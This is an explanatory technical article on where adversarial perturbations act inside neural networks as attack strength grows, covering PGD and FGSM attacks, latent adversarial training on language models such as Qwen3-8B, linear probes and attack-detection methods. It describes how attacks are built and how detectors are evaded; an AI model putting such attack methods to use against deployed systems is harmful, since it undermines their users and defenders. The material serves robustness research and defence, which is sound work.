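# Where adversarial perturbations act inside a neural network as the attack gets stronger

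## What it means for a perturbation to sit in a layer

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a neural network's input, chosen to make the network err. For example, an attacker can make a classifier label a photo of a dog as a car by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Language models have the same weakness. A network processes its input in stages called layers, and researchers have studied at which layers the perturbation has its effect and whether those layers differ when the attacker can make a larger change. "At which layer" has three common meanings and "larger" has at least four, so a result under one meaning cannot be substituted for a result under another.

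### Layers, activations and attacks

A layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using learned weights, usually applies a simple nonlinear function (often setting negative values to zero), and passes the new list on. A layer's output for a given input is called its activation, or representation. In an image classifier, the first list holds pixel values and the last holds one score per class. A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector called an embedding. Most current language models are transformers, in which each layer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Training adjusts the weights to lower a loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct answer a low probability.

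Write x for the input, y for its correct label, f for the network and L for the loss. An attack is then a search for the change δ that solves

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The limit ε is the attack budget. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) treats this search as the inner half of a larger problem. The attacker looks for the δ that makes the loss largest, and the developer looks for weights that keep that worst loss small. Developers approach their outer half through adversarial training, which means training on attacked inputs with their correct labels. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) calls x + δ an adversarial example if it stays within the budget and the network's answer changes. In a targeted attack, the answer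 must change to a specific class the attacker chose.

The bars in ‖δ‖ stand for a norm, a measure of size, and two norms are common. For δ = (3, −4, 0), the L2 norm is the ordinary length, √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5, and the L-infinity norm is the largest absolute value of any entry, which is 4. An L-infinity budget of 4 permits (4, 4, 4), whose L2 norm is about 6.9, but rules out (0, 5, 0), which an L2 budget of 5 permits. L-infinity therefore suits an attacker who changes every coordinate a little, while L2 lets the attacker concentrate the whole change in a few coordinates.

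Most image experiments use L-infinity with ε = 8/255. Image files commonly store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets every colour value of every pixel change by up to 8, about 3% of the range. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values per image. If all of them change by the full amount, the L2 norm of the change is about 1.74 on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1.

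Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a large network, so attackers approximate it. The usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step the attacker computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, moves a short distance that way, and returns to the allowed region if the move has left it:

next x = Π[current x + α · sign(gradient of L)].

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection back to the allowed region. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of size 2 inside a budget of 8, both on the 0–255 scale. If the attack starts from the clean image, a colour value that the gradient pushes the same way every time reaches its limit after four steps, and the projection holds it there for the remaining three. They actually started from a random point inside the budget. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random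 points around single images and found that the final losses were close together, so they treated PGD as about as strong as any gradient-based attack. This evidence isn't proof, so robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly under attack, is only an upper estimate that a better attack may lower.

### Three meanings of location

Someone who says that an attack "acts in the late layers" may have run any of three quite different experiments.

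One way to locate a perturbation is to feed the network a clean input and its attacked version and compare the activations layer by layer. The attacker changes only the input, and the layers are where the effect is measured. This gives a layer profile, which lists a chosen measure of the attack's effect for every layer from first to last. The measure may be the size of the change in the activations, or the accuracy of a simple classifier at predicting the correct label from that layer's activations.

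A perturbation can also be added directly to an inner activation instead of the input. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, describe both kinds of attack by splitting the network at some layer into a front part f₁ and a back part f₂. An input perturbation δ is added before f₁ and maximises the loss L(f₂(f₁(x + δ)), y), while a latent perturbation is added after f₁ and maximises L(f₂(f₁(x) + δ), y). By repeating the latent attack at each layer with the same limit on the size of δ, an experimenter can find the layer where the perturbation does the most damage.

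Casper and colleagues trained models to behave correctly under latent perturbations (latent adversarial training) to cover failures that developers had not foreseen. They did not assume that a real attacker could reach the activations. They tried different layers and chose the ones that gave the best clean and robust performance after training. In transformers, these were fairly early, such as layer 3 of 24 in one text classifier. This method finds the most useful layer to train against, which need not be the most fragile one.

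The remaining type of experiment changes the network's weights. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) reset some blocks of layers in trained image classifiers and retrained those blocks on attacked images, keeping the other layers frozen. Retraining early blocks made the networks much more robust, but retraining only late blocks did not. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (2019) reverses the procedure by resetting the last layers of a robust network and retraining them on clean images. The network stayed robust when only the final layers were retrained, but robustness dropped suddenly as retraining extended to earlier layers. Both experiments identify the weights on which robustness depends, but they don't measure where the perturbation is large.

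A toy network shows how different ways of locating a perturbation can give different answers. Its three layers each multiply a single number, by 10, 0.5 and 2, so an input of 1 gives activations of 10, 5 and 10. Adding 0.1 to the input changes these activations by 1, 0.5 and 1. Of the two inner layers, the first therefore shows the larger effect, because it multiplies the input perturbation by 10. But a change of 0.1 inserted directly after the first layer moves the output by only 0.1, while the same change after the second layer moves it by 0.2. A latent perturbation of fixed size thus does less harm at the inner layer where the input perturbation is larger. Halving any one of the three weights halves the output's response to the input, so this network has no single layer to repair.

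Casper and colleagues point out that some inner activations in real networks correspond to no possible input. A layer may be extremely sensitive to a direction in which no change of pixels or words could push it, and only a latent attack can find that direction.

### Four meanings of a stronger attack

Attack budget, unless qualified, means the limit ε on the size of the perturbation. A larger ε enlarges the region that the attacker may search, so the highest loss in that region cannot fall. *SORA* (2026), which introduces a fast method of adversarial training, gives CIFAR-10 results for networks trained at four budgets. Accuracy under ten-step PGD was about 67% for the network trained at 4/255 and 27% for the one trained at 16/255, but these networks have different weights, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the attack. Mądry and colleagues isolated that effect by holding the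 network fixed and varying ε at test time. Their network for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, remained robust at budgets up to the one used in training, but its accuracy dropped sharply at slightly larger budgets.

More optimisation steps also make an attack stronger, because the attacker searches the same allowed region more thoroughly. Against the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, going from 7 steps to 20 at an unchanged ε of 8 lowered accuracy from 50.0% to 45.8%. If an experimenter raises ε to 16 but keeps seven steps of size 2, an attack that starts at the clean image can change each pixel value by at most 14, so it can't reach the edge of the larger region. Stevinson and colleagues avoid this by setting the step size to a quarter of ε and taking 50 steps.

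An attacker may also gain more places to act, which in language models usually means more tokens. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes a latent attack confined to the final 20 tokens at one chosen layer. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), which trains the small language model GPT-2 on perturbed embeddings, lets the attacker alter every ordinary token, with a separate limit for each. When each token has its own limit, the total perturbation can grow with the number of tokens. If each of 100 tokens may move by ε in the L2 norm, the whole perturbation can reach 10ε.

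Attacking several layers at once can allow a larger total perturbation than attacking one. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) attacked the language model Qwen3-8B during training at its embeddings and at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, using 16 PGD steps and an L2 radius of 6. If a radius of 6 applies separately at each of five places, the combined perturbation can have an L2 norm of up to 6√5, or about 13.4. An attack on several layers may therefore beat an attack on one because it is allowed a larger total perturbation, and not because of any special combination of layers.

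### Absolute and relative size

Even with steps, tokens and layers held constant, the same ε can change one layer proportionally more than another, because activations differ in size from layer to layer. A latent change of norm 2 is 20% of an activation of norm 10 but 2% of an activation of norm 100. The alternative is to fix the relative change, the norm of the change divided by the norm of the clean activation.

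| Norm of the clean activation | Relative size of a change of norm 2 | Norm of a 5% change |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 0.5 |
| 50 | 4% | 2.5 |
| 100 | 2% | 5 |

If the three rows were successive layers, an attack with a fixed norm of 2 would tend to make the last layer look the sturdiest, and part of that sturdiness would be mere scale. A fixed 5% attack would give the last layer ten times the absolute change that the first one gets. The toy network is an extreme case. The input change of 0.1 is 10% of the input, and at every layer it remains 10% of the activation, so the relative profile is flat where the absolute profile goes up and down. (In real networks a perturbation can also grow or shrink relative to the activation as it travels.)

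Published perturbation budgets can be relative or absolute. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) sets its MNIST limit as a share of the image's norm, which is about 9.2, so a relative ε of 0.150 is an absolute radius of about 1.4. The GPT-2 experiments used limits of 5%, 7.5% or 10% of the mean embedding norm. Merzouk and colleagues used an absolute radius of 6. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* also lists absolute radii in its best settings for latent adversarial training: 1.0 at layer 4 of Llama-3.1-8B, 1.5 at layer 8 of Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.5 at layer 4 of Pythia-1.4B. Without the activation norms at those layers, we can't tell which of the three models faced the largest relative perturbation.

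Relative size can also mislead, because an activation may contain a large component that is nearly the same for every input. This component raises the norm without helping the network tell inputs apart. Individual coordinates also vary by different amounts, a problem that Casper and colleagues raised and tried to address by testing a normalised distance alongside the plain one. They saw no clear difference in their results, but they compared models after training, not the sensitivity of one layer against another. With an L-infinity limit, the L2 size of the perturbation also depends on the width of the layer. A limit of ε on every coordinate permits an L2 norm of 100ε in a layer of 10,000 numbers, but only 10ε in a layer of 100.

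### Linear probes

Researchers often use a linear probe to see how an attack changes the content of an activation, not just its size. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method for image classifiers. Alain and Bengio froze the trained network and trained a separate classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict the correct label from one layer's activation h alone. W and b are the probe's weights, and softmax turns its scores into probabilities. On the image classifier ResNet-50, the probes' error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% after the last block.

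That fall reflects an increase in linear separability, which is how easily a weighted sum can pick out the class. Deeper layers can't hold more information about the label, since each layer computes its output from the one before and can only preserve or lose what was there. Poor probe accuracy at an early layer is therefore not evidence that the information is missing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of interpretability methods.

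High probe accuracy can also mislead. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, lists the main objections, above all that a probe finds correlations, so it can recover a property that the network never uses. A probe may also memorise its training data, which researchers can check by training a second probe on random labels and measuring how far the real one outperforms it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that a probe can seem to detect a concept that the activation lacks. In its experiments, the probe scored about 50%, which is chance, when the concept was uncorrelated with everything else in the data, but its accuracy rose when the concept was correlated with a feature that the activation did contain. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then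 test by intervening on the activations. Even then, if deleting the direction that a probe found doesn't change the network's behaviour, the network may hold the same information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues note.

An attack can change an activation without changing the probe's scores. If the activation changes by Δh, the scores change by exactly WΔh. With ten classes and an activation of 2,048 numbers, W has ten rows, so the activation can move in at least 2,038 independent directions without affecting the probe. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, put probes on every layer of a ResNet152 and attacked its final output at 8/255. The probes' predictions shifted toward the attacker's target class only in the very last layers. Siddiqui and Breuel, however, plotted the activations of a ResNet-50 and found that clean and attacked images already differed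 substantially after the first block. The networks and measures differ, but both observations could hold for a single model if its early activations moved mostly in directions that don't affect the probes. A layer can also be vulnerable even if its probe survives an attack on the final output. When Fort and Lakshminarayanan attacked the probe of an early or middle layer instead, accuracy at that layer fell to zero.

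## How a small input change grows from layer to layer

An input perturbation reaches a late layer only through the layers before it, each of which can stretch, shrink or turn the change. Under a linear approximation, which is accurate for very small perturbations, the layer profile keeps its shape if the attacker makes the change larger without altering its direction. The location where the perturbation acts can therefore shift only if the network responds nonlinearly to the larger change or the attacker picks a different direction.

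### The first-order account

Write h_l(x) for the activation of layer l when the network receives x. For a small δ,

h_l(x + δ) − h_l(x) ≈ J_l δ.

J_l is the Jacobian, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of the activation changes as the j-th number of the input changes. The chain rule turns it into a product with one factor for each layer up to l:

J_l = M_l M_{l−1} ⋯ M_1.

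M_k holds the rates of change for layer k alone. If the layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix W_k and then sets negative results to zero (ReLU), M_k is W_k with zeros in the rows of units that output zero.

An attack of size ε in the direction of a unit vector u is δ = εu. To first order, it changes the activation at layer l by a vector of norm ε‖J_l u‖, where J_l is the Jacobian of that activation with respect to the input. Doubling ε therefore doubles the change at every layer. The relative change doubles too, because the clean activation doesn't depend on the attack. If the relative changes at three successive layers are 1%, 2% and 8%, they become 2%, 4% and 16%, and the last is still four times the middle one.

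Each layer also has a limit on how far it can stretch a change. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) states that, in a ReLU network, the norm of the change after a layer is at most σ_max(W) times the norm before it, where σ_max(W) is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can lengthen any vector. This holds for changes of any size because setting negative values to zero never moves two numbers further apart. A layer must shrink the change if σ_max is below 1, and can stretch it only if σ_max is above 1 and the change points in a suitable direction.

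Multiplying these limits can greatly overstate the growth. Suppose one layer multiplies its first coordinate by 3 and its second by 0.5, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a σ_max of 3, so the combined limit is ninefold growth, but the two layers together lengthen every vector by a factor of only 1.5. The limit is also the same at every budget, so it can't be used to predict a shift as the budget grows.

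Theoretical results conflict on how a perturbation's growth depends on depth. According to *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016), a perturbation at any layer grows exponentially with the number of layers that follow. If each of those layers multiplies it by 1.5, a perturbation inserted ten layers before the output grows about 58-fold, compared with 2.25-fold for one inserted two layers before. Consistent with this, an experiment in the same paper showed that noise in a single layer of a CIFAR-10 network reduced accuracy more when that layer was an early one. However, the noise was random, so it may have missed the directions an attacker would choose.

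*Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks* (2026), which concerns limited numerical precision, instead assumes that a relative perturbation of a given size has the same relative effect on the logits (the final class scores before softmax) whichever hidden layer it is inserted at. On average, then, the hidden layers neither enlarge nor shrink a relative change. This is easiest to imagine in a residual network, where a layer computes h + sF(h), adding s times a new term to the old activation h. When s is small, most of the change passes through unchanged. Neither paper establishes how an attack grows in a particular trained network, so researchers have to measure it.

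### What can change the shape of the profile

The first-order account fails once the perturbation is large enough to switch units on or off. For example, a ReLU unit whose weighted sum is −0.3 on the clean image outputs 0. If an attack raises the sum by 2ε, the sum is −0.1 at ε = 0.1 and the output is still 0. The output is 0.1 at ε = 0.2 and 0.5 at ε = 0.4, so this second doubling of ε makes it five times as large. If an attack instead lowers the sum of a unit that outputs 0.1 on the clean image, the output can fall by at most 0.1, however large ε is.

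Saturation similarly limits how far the output of other units can rise. A sigmoid unit outputs a value between 0 and 1, so a unit at 0.9 can rise by at most 0.1. A classifier's output probabilities have the same limits.

Normalisation can cap the change in a whole layer. Some networks rescale each activation to a fixed length, so the clean and attacked versions can differ by at most twice that length. If the change is at right angles to the clean activation, a relative change of 10% before rescaling remains about 10% afterwards, but a change of 100% becomes 77%, and one of 1,000% becomes 134%. Batch normalisation, common in image classifiers, does not cap the change at test time, because it then uses stored averages and acts as a fixed linear map.

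With PGD, the direction of the perturbation may also change as ε rises. PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, so a larger budget can lead it to a region where the loss rises fastest in a different direction. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step from the clean image, δ = ε · sign(gradient of L), so its direction is the same at every ε unless a pixel hits the limit of its valid range. If an FGSM profile changes shape as ε rises, the change must therefore come mainly from the network's nonlinear response. An experimenter could separate the effect of direction from that of nonlinearity by scaling up the perturbation PGD found at a small ε and comparing its profile with that of a new PGD attack at the larger ε.

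### Amplification ratios

If r_l is the relative change at layer l, the amplification ratio a_l = r_l / r_{l−1} is the factor by which the relative change grows from layer l−1 to layer l. The relative change at the final layer is the relative change of the input multiplied by all of these ratios.

Suppose an attack changes the input by 1%, and four successive transitions between layers multiply the relative change by ratios of 1.2, 1.1, 6 and 1.3. The relative change is then 1.2% after the first transition, 1.32% after the second, 7.92% after the third and 10.3% after the fourth. Because the ratios multiply, their logarithms add, so each transition's share of the logarithmic growth is its logarithm divided by the sum. The natural logarithm of 6 is 1.79 and the four logarithms sum to 2.33, so the third transition accounts for about 77% of the growth. The others account for 8%, 4% and 11%.

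The breakdown would be different in percentage points. The fourth transition adds 2.4 points and the first adds 0.2, mainly because the fourth receives a much larger change. Logarithmic shares don't depend on the order of the transitions, but they are awkward when a ratio is below 1, because its logarithm is negative and the remaining shares add up to more than 100%.

Now let the attacker double the input change to 2%. By the first-order account, the profile would be 2.4%, 2.64%, 15.8% and 20.6%, with the same shares as before. But suppose the third layer is close to saturation and its ratio falls as the change gets larger, while the other ratios stay the same:

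| Input change | Third ratio | After transition 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Third transition's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6 | 1.2% | 1.32% | 7.92% | 10.3% | 77% |
| 2% | 3 | 2.4% | 2.64% | 7.92% | 10.3% | 67% |
| 8% | 1.2 | 9.6% | 10.6% | 12.7% | 16.5% | 25% |

From the first row to the second, the change in the early layers doubles, while the change in the late layers stays the same. In the last row, the fourth transition has the largest share of the growth, 36%, although its ratio is 1.3 in every row. An experimenter who looked for the transition with the most growth would report that the attack had moved one layer deeper, but one who looked for the layer with the largest relative change would report no movement, because that is the last layer in every row.

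### Measurements of growth from 2022

Researchers compared the activations of clean and attacked images layer by layer well before anyone varied the attack budget. *Layer-wise Regularized Adversarial Training using Layers Sustainability Analysis (LSA) framework* (2022) measured the relative change in activations in four network architectures. With trainable layers numbered from 0, the change was largest at layer 2 in two networks, layer 0 in another and layer 1 in the last. PGD caused much larger relative changes than FGSM in every experiment.

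In *Deviations in Representations Induced by Adversarial Attacks*, Steinberg and Munro (2022) followed 9,267 CIFAR-10 test images through a ResNet-18 that classified them all correctly, and recorded activations at ten checkpoints, from the input image to the final choice of class. To make the checkpoints comparable, they divided the distance between a clean image and its attacked version by the average distance between two clean images at the same checkpoint, computed over all of the nearly 43 million pairs. A value of 1 means the attack moved the image as far as the average distance between two clean images. Because the measure uses differences between activations, it is unaffected by the component they all share.

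Steinberg and Munro used FGSM, a version of PGD without the random start, and the Carlini–Wagner attack (CW), which searches for a small change that causes an error instead of using a fixed budget. FGSM and PGD had a budget of ε = 3/255. FGSM fooled the network on 83.2% of the images, PGD on 99.7%, and CW on all of them. Steinberg and Munro kept only the successful cases, so the last checkpoint had the same value for every image.

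The average deviation grew with depth under all three attacks, except for a dip between the pooled activation of 512 numbers at checkpoint 7 and the ten class scores at checkpoint 8. It rose most smoothly under the repeated-step attack, whereas FGSM produced a visible jump just after the class scores and CW produced one at the very end. CW also disturbed the inner layers least. FGSM and the repeated-step attack had the same ε, so their different profiles show that the choice of direction matters even when the budget doesn't change. Neither attack ran at a second value of ε, so the experiment can't show the effect of a larger budget.

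### *A Few Large Shifts*

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for detecting attacked images, based on the assumption that the change caused by an attack grows disproportionately at a small number of transitions between layers and stays about the same size at the others. The revised version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, tests this assumption much more broadly than the original preprint.

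Their measure of change at layer k is

d_k = ‖z_k(x′) − z_k(x)‖² / D_k,

where z_k is the activation, x′ is the altered image and D_k is the number of values in the activation. This is the average squared change per coordinate. They then measure how much d grows from one stage of the network to the next, with a small constant in the calculation to keep it stable. Unlike the amplification ratio, this growth doesn't take the size of the clean activation into account. If a layer simply doubles every number it receives, the relative change stays the same but d quadruples.

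To decide which growth counts as large, Yun and colleagues compared attacks with three harmless changes: random crops, horizontal flips and random noise. For each transition, they pooled the growth under these changes and set a bound at the mean plus three standard deviations. They tested ResNet-18, ResNet-34, VGG-11 and VGG-13 (VGG is an older design without residual connections). They trained each network separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) and ImageNet (a large photo collection with 1,000 classes). They then attacked the networks at 8/255 with FGSM, PGD, CW and AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

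On average, 87.5% of attacked images exceeded the bound at one or more transitions, compared with 3.6% of harmlessly altered images. The rate was highest for PGD, at 99.9%, and lowest for CW, at about 76%.

| Dataset | Networks | Attacked images over a bound | Share of growth at the largest transition | Where the largest growth most often occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 97.5%, 89.8% | 89.9%, 75.8% | last embedding to class scores |
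| CIFAR-10 | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 95.8%, 96.8% | 67.0%, 62.7% | last embedding to class scores |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 83.5%, 84.1% | 59.8%, 50.8% | third to fourth residual stage |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 82.3%, 83.9% | 79.6%, 77.6% | fourth to fifth stage |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18, ResNet-34 | 84.6%, 86.2% | 75.7%, 71.4% | third to fourth residual stage |
| ImageNet | VGG-11, VGG-13 | 84.1%, 81.6% | 53.2%, 78.4% | input to first stage |

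The evidence that the large shifts are few is that the largest transition accounted for 70% of the total growth on average, while an even split across the networks' seven or eight transitions would give each about 13%. The 87.5% figure doesn't show this, since an image counts once whether it exceeds one bound or all of them. The 70% share is calculated by adding the growth factors themselves, not their logarithms, which gives the largest more weight. In the worked example with ratios of 1.2, 1.1, 6 and 1.3, squaring them as d does would give the third transition about 89% of the sum, compared with 77% of the logarithmic growth. Some of the concentration may also come from the network rather than the attack, because a transition that enlarges every kind of change would stand out for attacked images too. The bounds correct for this because each transition has its own, but the concentration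 figure doesn't.

In the table, the transition with the largest growth ranges from the first to the last, so no single layer amplifies attacks most in every network. Some of this variation may come from the division by D_k. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 end with an embedding of 512 numbers. If the last layer passed a change from 512 numbers to 10 class scores without altering its norm, the average squared change per coordinate would rise by a factor of 51. With 100 class scores it would rise by a factor of 5, and with 1,000 it would fall by about half. This effect would tend to produce the pattern in the table, where the last transition has the largest growth in all four CIFAR-10 networks and in none of the other eight. The datasets differ in other ways, so the match doesn't prove the explanation. But when Steinberg and Munro scaled the deviation by the distance between images in a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18,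 it fell at that same transition and only there, so whether the last layer appears to amplify the change most or shrink it may depend on the measure.

We can also interpret large growth in terms of Lipschitz constants. A layer's Lipschitz constant K is the largest factor by which it can increase the distance between two inputs, so d can grow by at most a factor of K² · D_k / D_{k+1}. Growth by a factor of 36 between two layers of equal width would mean that K is at least 6. On this interpretation, the few large shifts occur at layers that can stretch distances a lot, and the attack changes their inputs in a direction that they stretch. A layer with little growth may also have a large K, because it may stretch distances in directions that this attack never used.

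### Detection scores at different budgets

Yun and colleagues also varied ε from 0.01 to 0.1 (about 2.6/255 to 25.5/255) on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-110, using FGSM, PGD, AutoAttack and Square, an attack that needs only the network's output scores. They recorded the AUC of their detectors in this experiment, but not how d grew. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked image gets a higher detector score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 50% is equivalent to guessing.

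A detector in use has no clean copy of the image for comparison, so the two scores are computed without one. The first, recovery testing, uses small networks trained on clean images to reconstruct each inner activation from the last embedding. The score is high when the reconstruction errors are large and concentrated in a few layers. The second, logit-layer testing, applies mild transformations to the image and checks whether the output changes a lot while the inner activations change little. It also gives more weight to images for which the network's output is uncertain.

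As the attack budget grew, the AUC of recovery testing generally rose and that of logit-layer testing often fell, though the details depended on the attack. In the 2025 preprint, Yun and colleagues took this as a sign that the attack moves from the logit layer back to the intermediate layers. They suggested that each layer has a limited capacity for perturbation, so an attacker with a large budget uses up the logit layer's capacity and has to exploit other layers. In the revised text, they drop this interpretation and say only that the trends are compatible with the few-large-shifts hypothesis and that the proper test of it is to compare clean and altered activations directly.

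The more cautious wording is right, because the recovery score can rise even when the profile keeps the same shape. Suppose the squared reconstruction errors at three layers are 1, 2 and 3. The method measures concentration by applying a softmax to these errors, which gives shares of 9%, 24% and 67%. If doubling the perturbation doubles every error before squaring, the squared errors become 4, 8 and 12. Their proportions are unchanged, but the softmax shares become 0.03%, 1.8% and 98%. Both parts of the score, concentration and average error, therefore increase without any change in where the errors occur.

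A large reconstruction error at a layer doesn't prove that the attack changed that layer. If the attack alters only the last embedding, the recovery network receives a distorted input and may reconstruct the earlier activation wrongly even though that activation didn't change. In their proof that the method works, Yun and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the recovery networks' outputs barely change when the embedding changes, with a Lipschitz constant α far below 1. To first order, the error at layer l is then at least ‖J_l δ‖ − α‖J_L δ‖, minus the recovery network's error on clean images, where J_L is the Jacobian of the last embedding. If the embedding changes ten times as much as layer l, this lower bound is positive only if α is below 0.1.

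The logit-layer score can fall even when the perturbation grows at the same transitions as before, because the score also depends heavily on how uncertain the network is. When Yun and colleagues removed the uncertainty term, the AUC against PGD dropped from 98.6% to 59.4%. A larger budget may let the attacker push an image further into the wrong class, where the network is more confident, and this would change the score. The score also doesn't carry over well between settings. In the twelve networks at 8/255, practically no PGD image scored above the bound set by harmless changes, although nearly all of them showed abnormally large growth at some transition.

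Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025), in *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, also built a detector that relies on attacks affecting layers unequally. It predicts deep activations from early ones and checks whether the prediction matches the actual activations. A mismatch could come from a change in either the early or the deep activations, so the detector's success is also indirect evidence of where the attack acts.

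Another limitation is that the sweep's smallest L-infinity budget, 0.01, is probably already large enough for PGD to fool the network on most images. That budget permits an L2 norm of up to 0.55, and under PGD with an L2 limit, Yun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier kept 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.1 but only 0.7% at 0.3. If so, the sweep would miss a shift that happens while the attack is only beginning to succeed. Testing for a shift at L-infinity budgets above 0.01 would require computing the growth of d at every transition for each value of ε. Yun and colleagues measured that growth directly at 8/255 but relied on the detection scores for the sweep.

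## Which layers a standard image attack fools

A perturbation can change an activation considerably and still leave the correct class readable from it, so measuring how much the perturbation grows doesn't show which layers an attack fools. Linear probes test this more directly. In a large ResNet, attacks mostly fooled the layers near the one they targeted. This result is for a single attack budget and for attacks that target one layer. An attack on many layers at once can disrupt much more of a network with the same budget.

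### Probes on an attacked ResNet152

Fort and Lakshminarayanan adapted a ResNet152 pretrained on ImageNet to CIFAR-10. In their layer-by-layer experiments, they appear to have frozen the ImageNet weights and trained only a linear classifier on each layer's activations, for one pass through the training images. The classifier on the last layer produces the network's prediction, and the others serve as probes.

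The researchers attacked 128 images at a strength of 8/255, choosing each perturbation to make the last classifier pick a wrong class. They recorded each probe's accuracy and the average probability it gave to the true class and to the attacker's target class. Accuracy rose with depth on clean images. On attacked images, it stayed close to the clean accuracy until the very last layers, and the target class gained probability only there.

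The early layers provide the weakest evidence that class information survives the attack, because their probes often misclassify clean images, which leaves the attack fewer correct answers to overturn. The deeper probes that classify clean images well are more informative. They were trained only on clean images and still worked on attacked ones, so the class information must have survived in roughly its usual form.

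But the cause of the error must already be present before the last layers, in a component of the activation that the probes ignore. Suppose an inner activation is (3, 0.02), and the probe reads only the first number, as a score for "dog". The later layers keep that number as the dog score and multiply the second by 40 to get a car score of 0.8. If an attack raises the second number to 0.1, the car score becomes 4 and the network answers "car", but the inner probe still answers "dog". Probe accuracy at each layer therefore shows where the attack starts to change a linear classifier's answers, which may be much later than where the perturbation takes effect.

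Probes for simple concepts show a similar pattern in CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. An exploratory experiment used separate probes at each layer of CLIP's image encoder for concepts such as "ovaloid", "sphere" and "yellow". A repeated-step version of FGSM changed a photo of a lemon until a classifier built on the encoder labeled it a tomato. At layer 11, the last layer, the attack lowered the "ovaloid" probability and raised the "sphere" probability. The "sphere" probability didn't change at layers 0 and 6. When the target was a banana, which is also yellow, the "yellow" probability stayed the same at all three layers.

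The CLIP result rests on a few example images. The "sphere" probe worked less well in early layers even on clean images, so its flat response there may partly reflect a poor probe. The attack became stronger only by taking more optimisation steps at a fixed ε, so the experiment shows how the effect develops during one search but doesn't test the effect of a larger ε.

### Attacks on a single layer

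Fort and Lakshminarayanan also aimed attacks at the inner probes. If g_a is the probe at layer a and h_a is that layer's activation, the attacker looks for the δ that solves

maximise L(g_a(h_a(x + δ)), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255.

This is still an input perturbation. For each choice of a, they attacked 512 images and measured probe accuracy at every layer.

Attacks on early, middle or late layers mainly affected probes in the same part of the network. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe this as a rough three-way split and call the effect adversarial layer de-correlation.

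An attack can fool the probe on an early layer without fooling the later layers that depend on that layer, probably because the probe isn't part of the network. The attack moves the early activation in directions that the probe uses, but the later layers may make little use of them.

We can see how de-correlation might arise by looking at gradients. Let the margin at layer a be the probe's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong class, and let v_a be the gradient of that margin with respect to the pixel values. To first order, the strongest attack on layer a is

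δ = −ε · sign(v_a).

This changes the margin at another layer b by −ε times the dot product of v_b and sign(v_a). Suppose every entry of both gradients has size c, but the signs in v_a are unrelated to those in v_b. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the margin at layer a falls by 3,072εc. At layer b, the contributions mostly cancel, and the margin moves up or down by about √3,072 · εc, or 55εc. The attack then harms layer b no more than random noise of the same size would. Gradients at neighbouring layers are presumably more alike, which would explain why the damage spreads to layers near the target.

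A 2024 workshop paper, *Standard adversarial attacks only fool the final layer*, reports the same two findings: attacks on the output leave early and intermediate representations largely faithful to the original class, and attacks on an intermediate layer have a limited effect on the layers before and after it. It also uses ResNet152 models and CIFAR-10, so it doesn't show whether the findings hold for other architectures.

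Yu, Gao and Xu got a conflicting result in *LAFEAT*. They also trained classifiers on inner layers and ran PGD against the loss of one such classifier. They attacked the 17th convolutional layer of an ordinarily trained WideResNet (a ResNet with wider layers), using CIFAR-10 images of airplanes. The attack scrambled features throughout the network and made the final output wrong. The difference between clean and attacked features increased in the deeper layers.

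Yu and colleagues then attacked individual residual blocks in seven networks trained to resist attacks. Perturbations aimed at an early block often made the final output wrong too. These networks may be a special case, because a defence can make the gradient of the output a poor guide for the attacker while leaving the gradients of inner layers useful. But this doesn't explain the result for the ordinary WideResNet.

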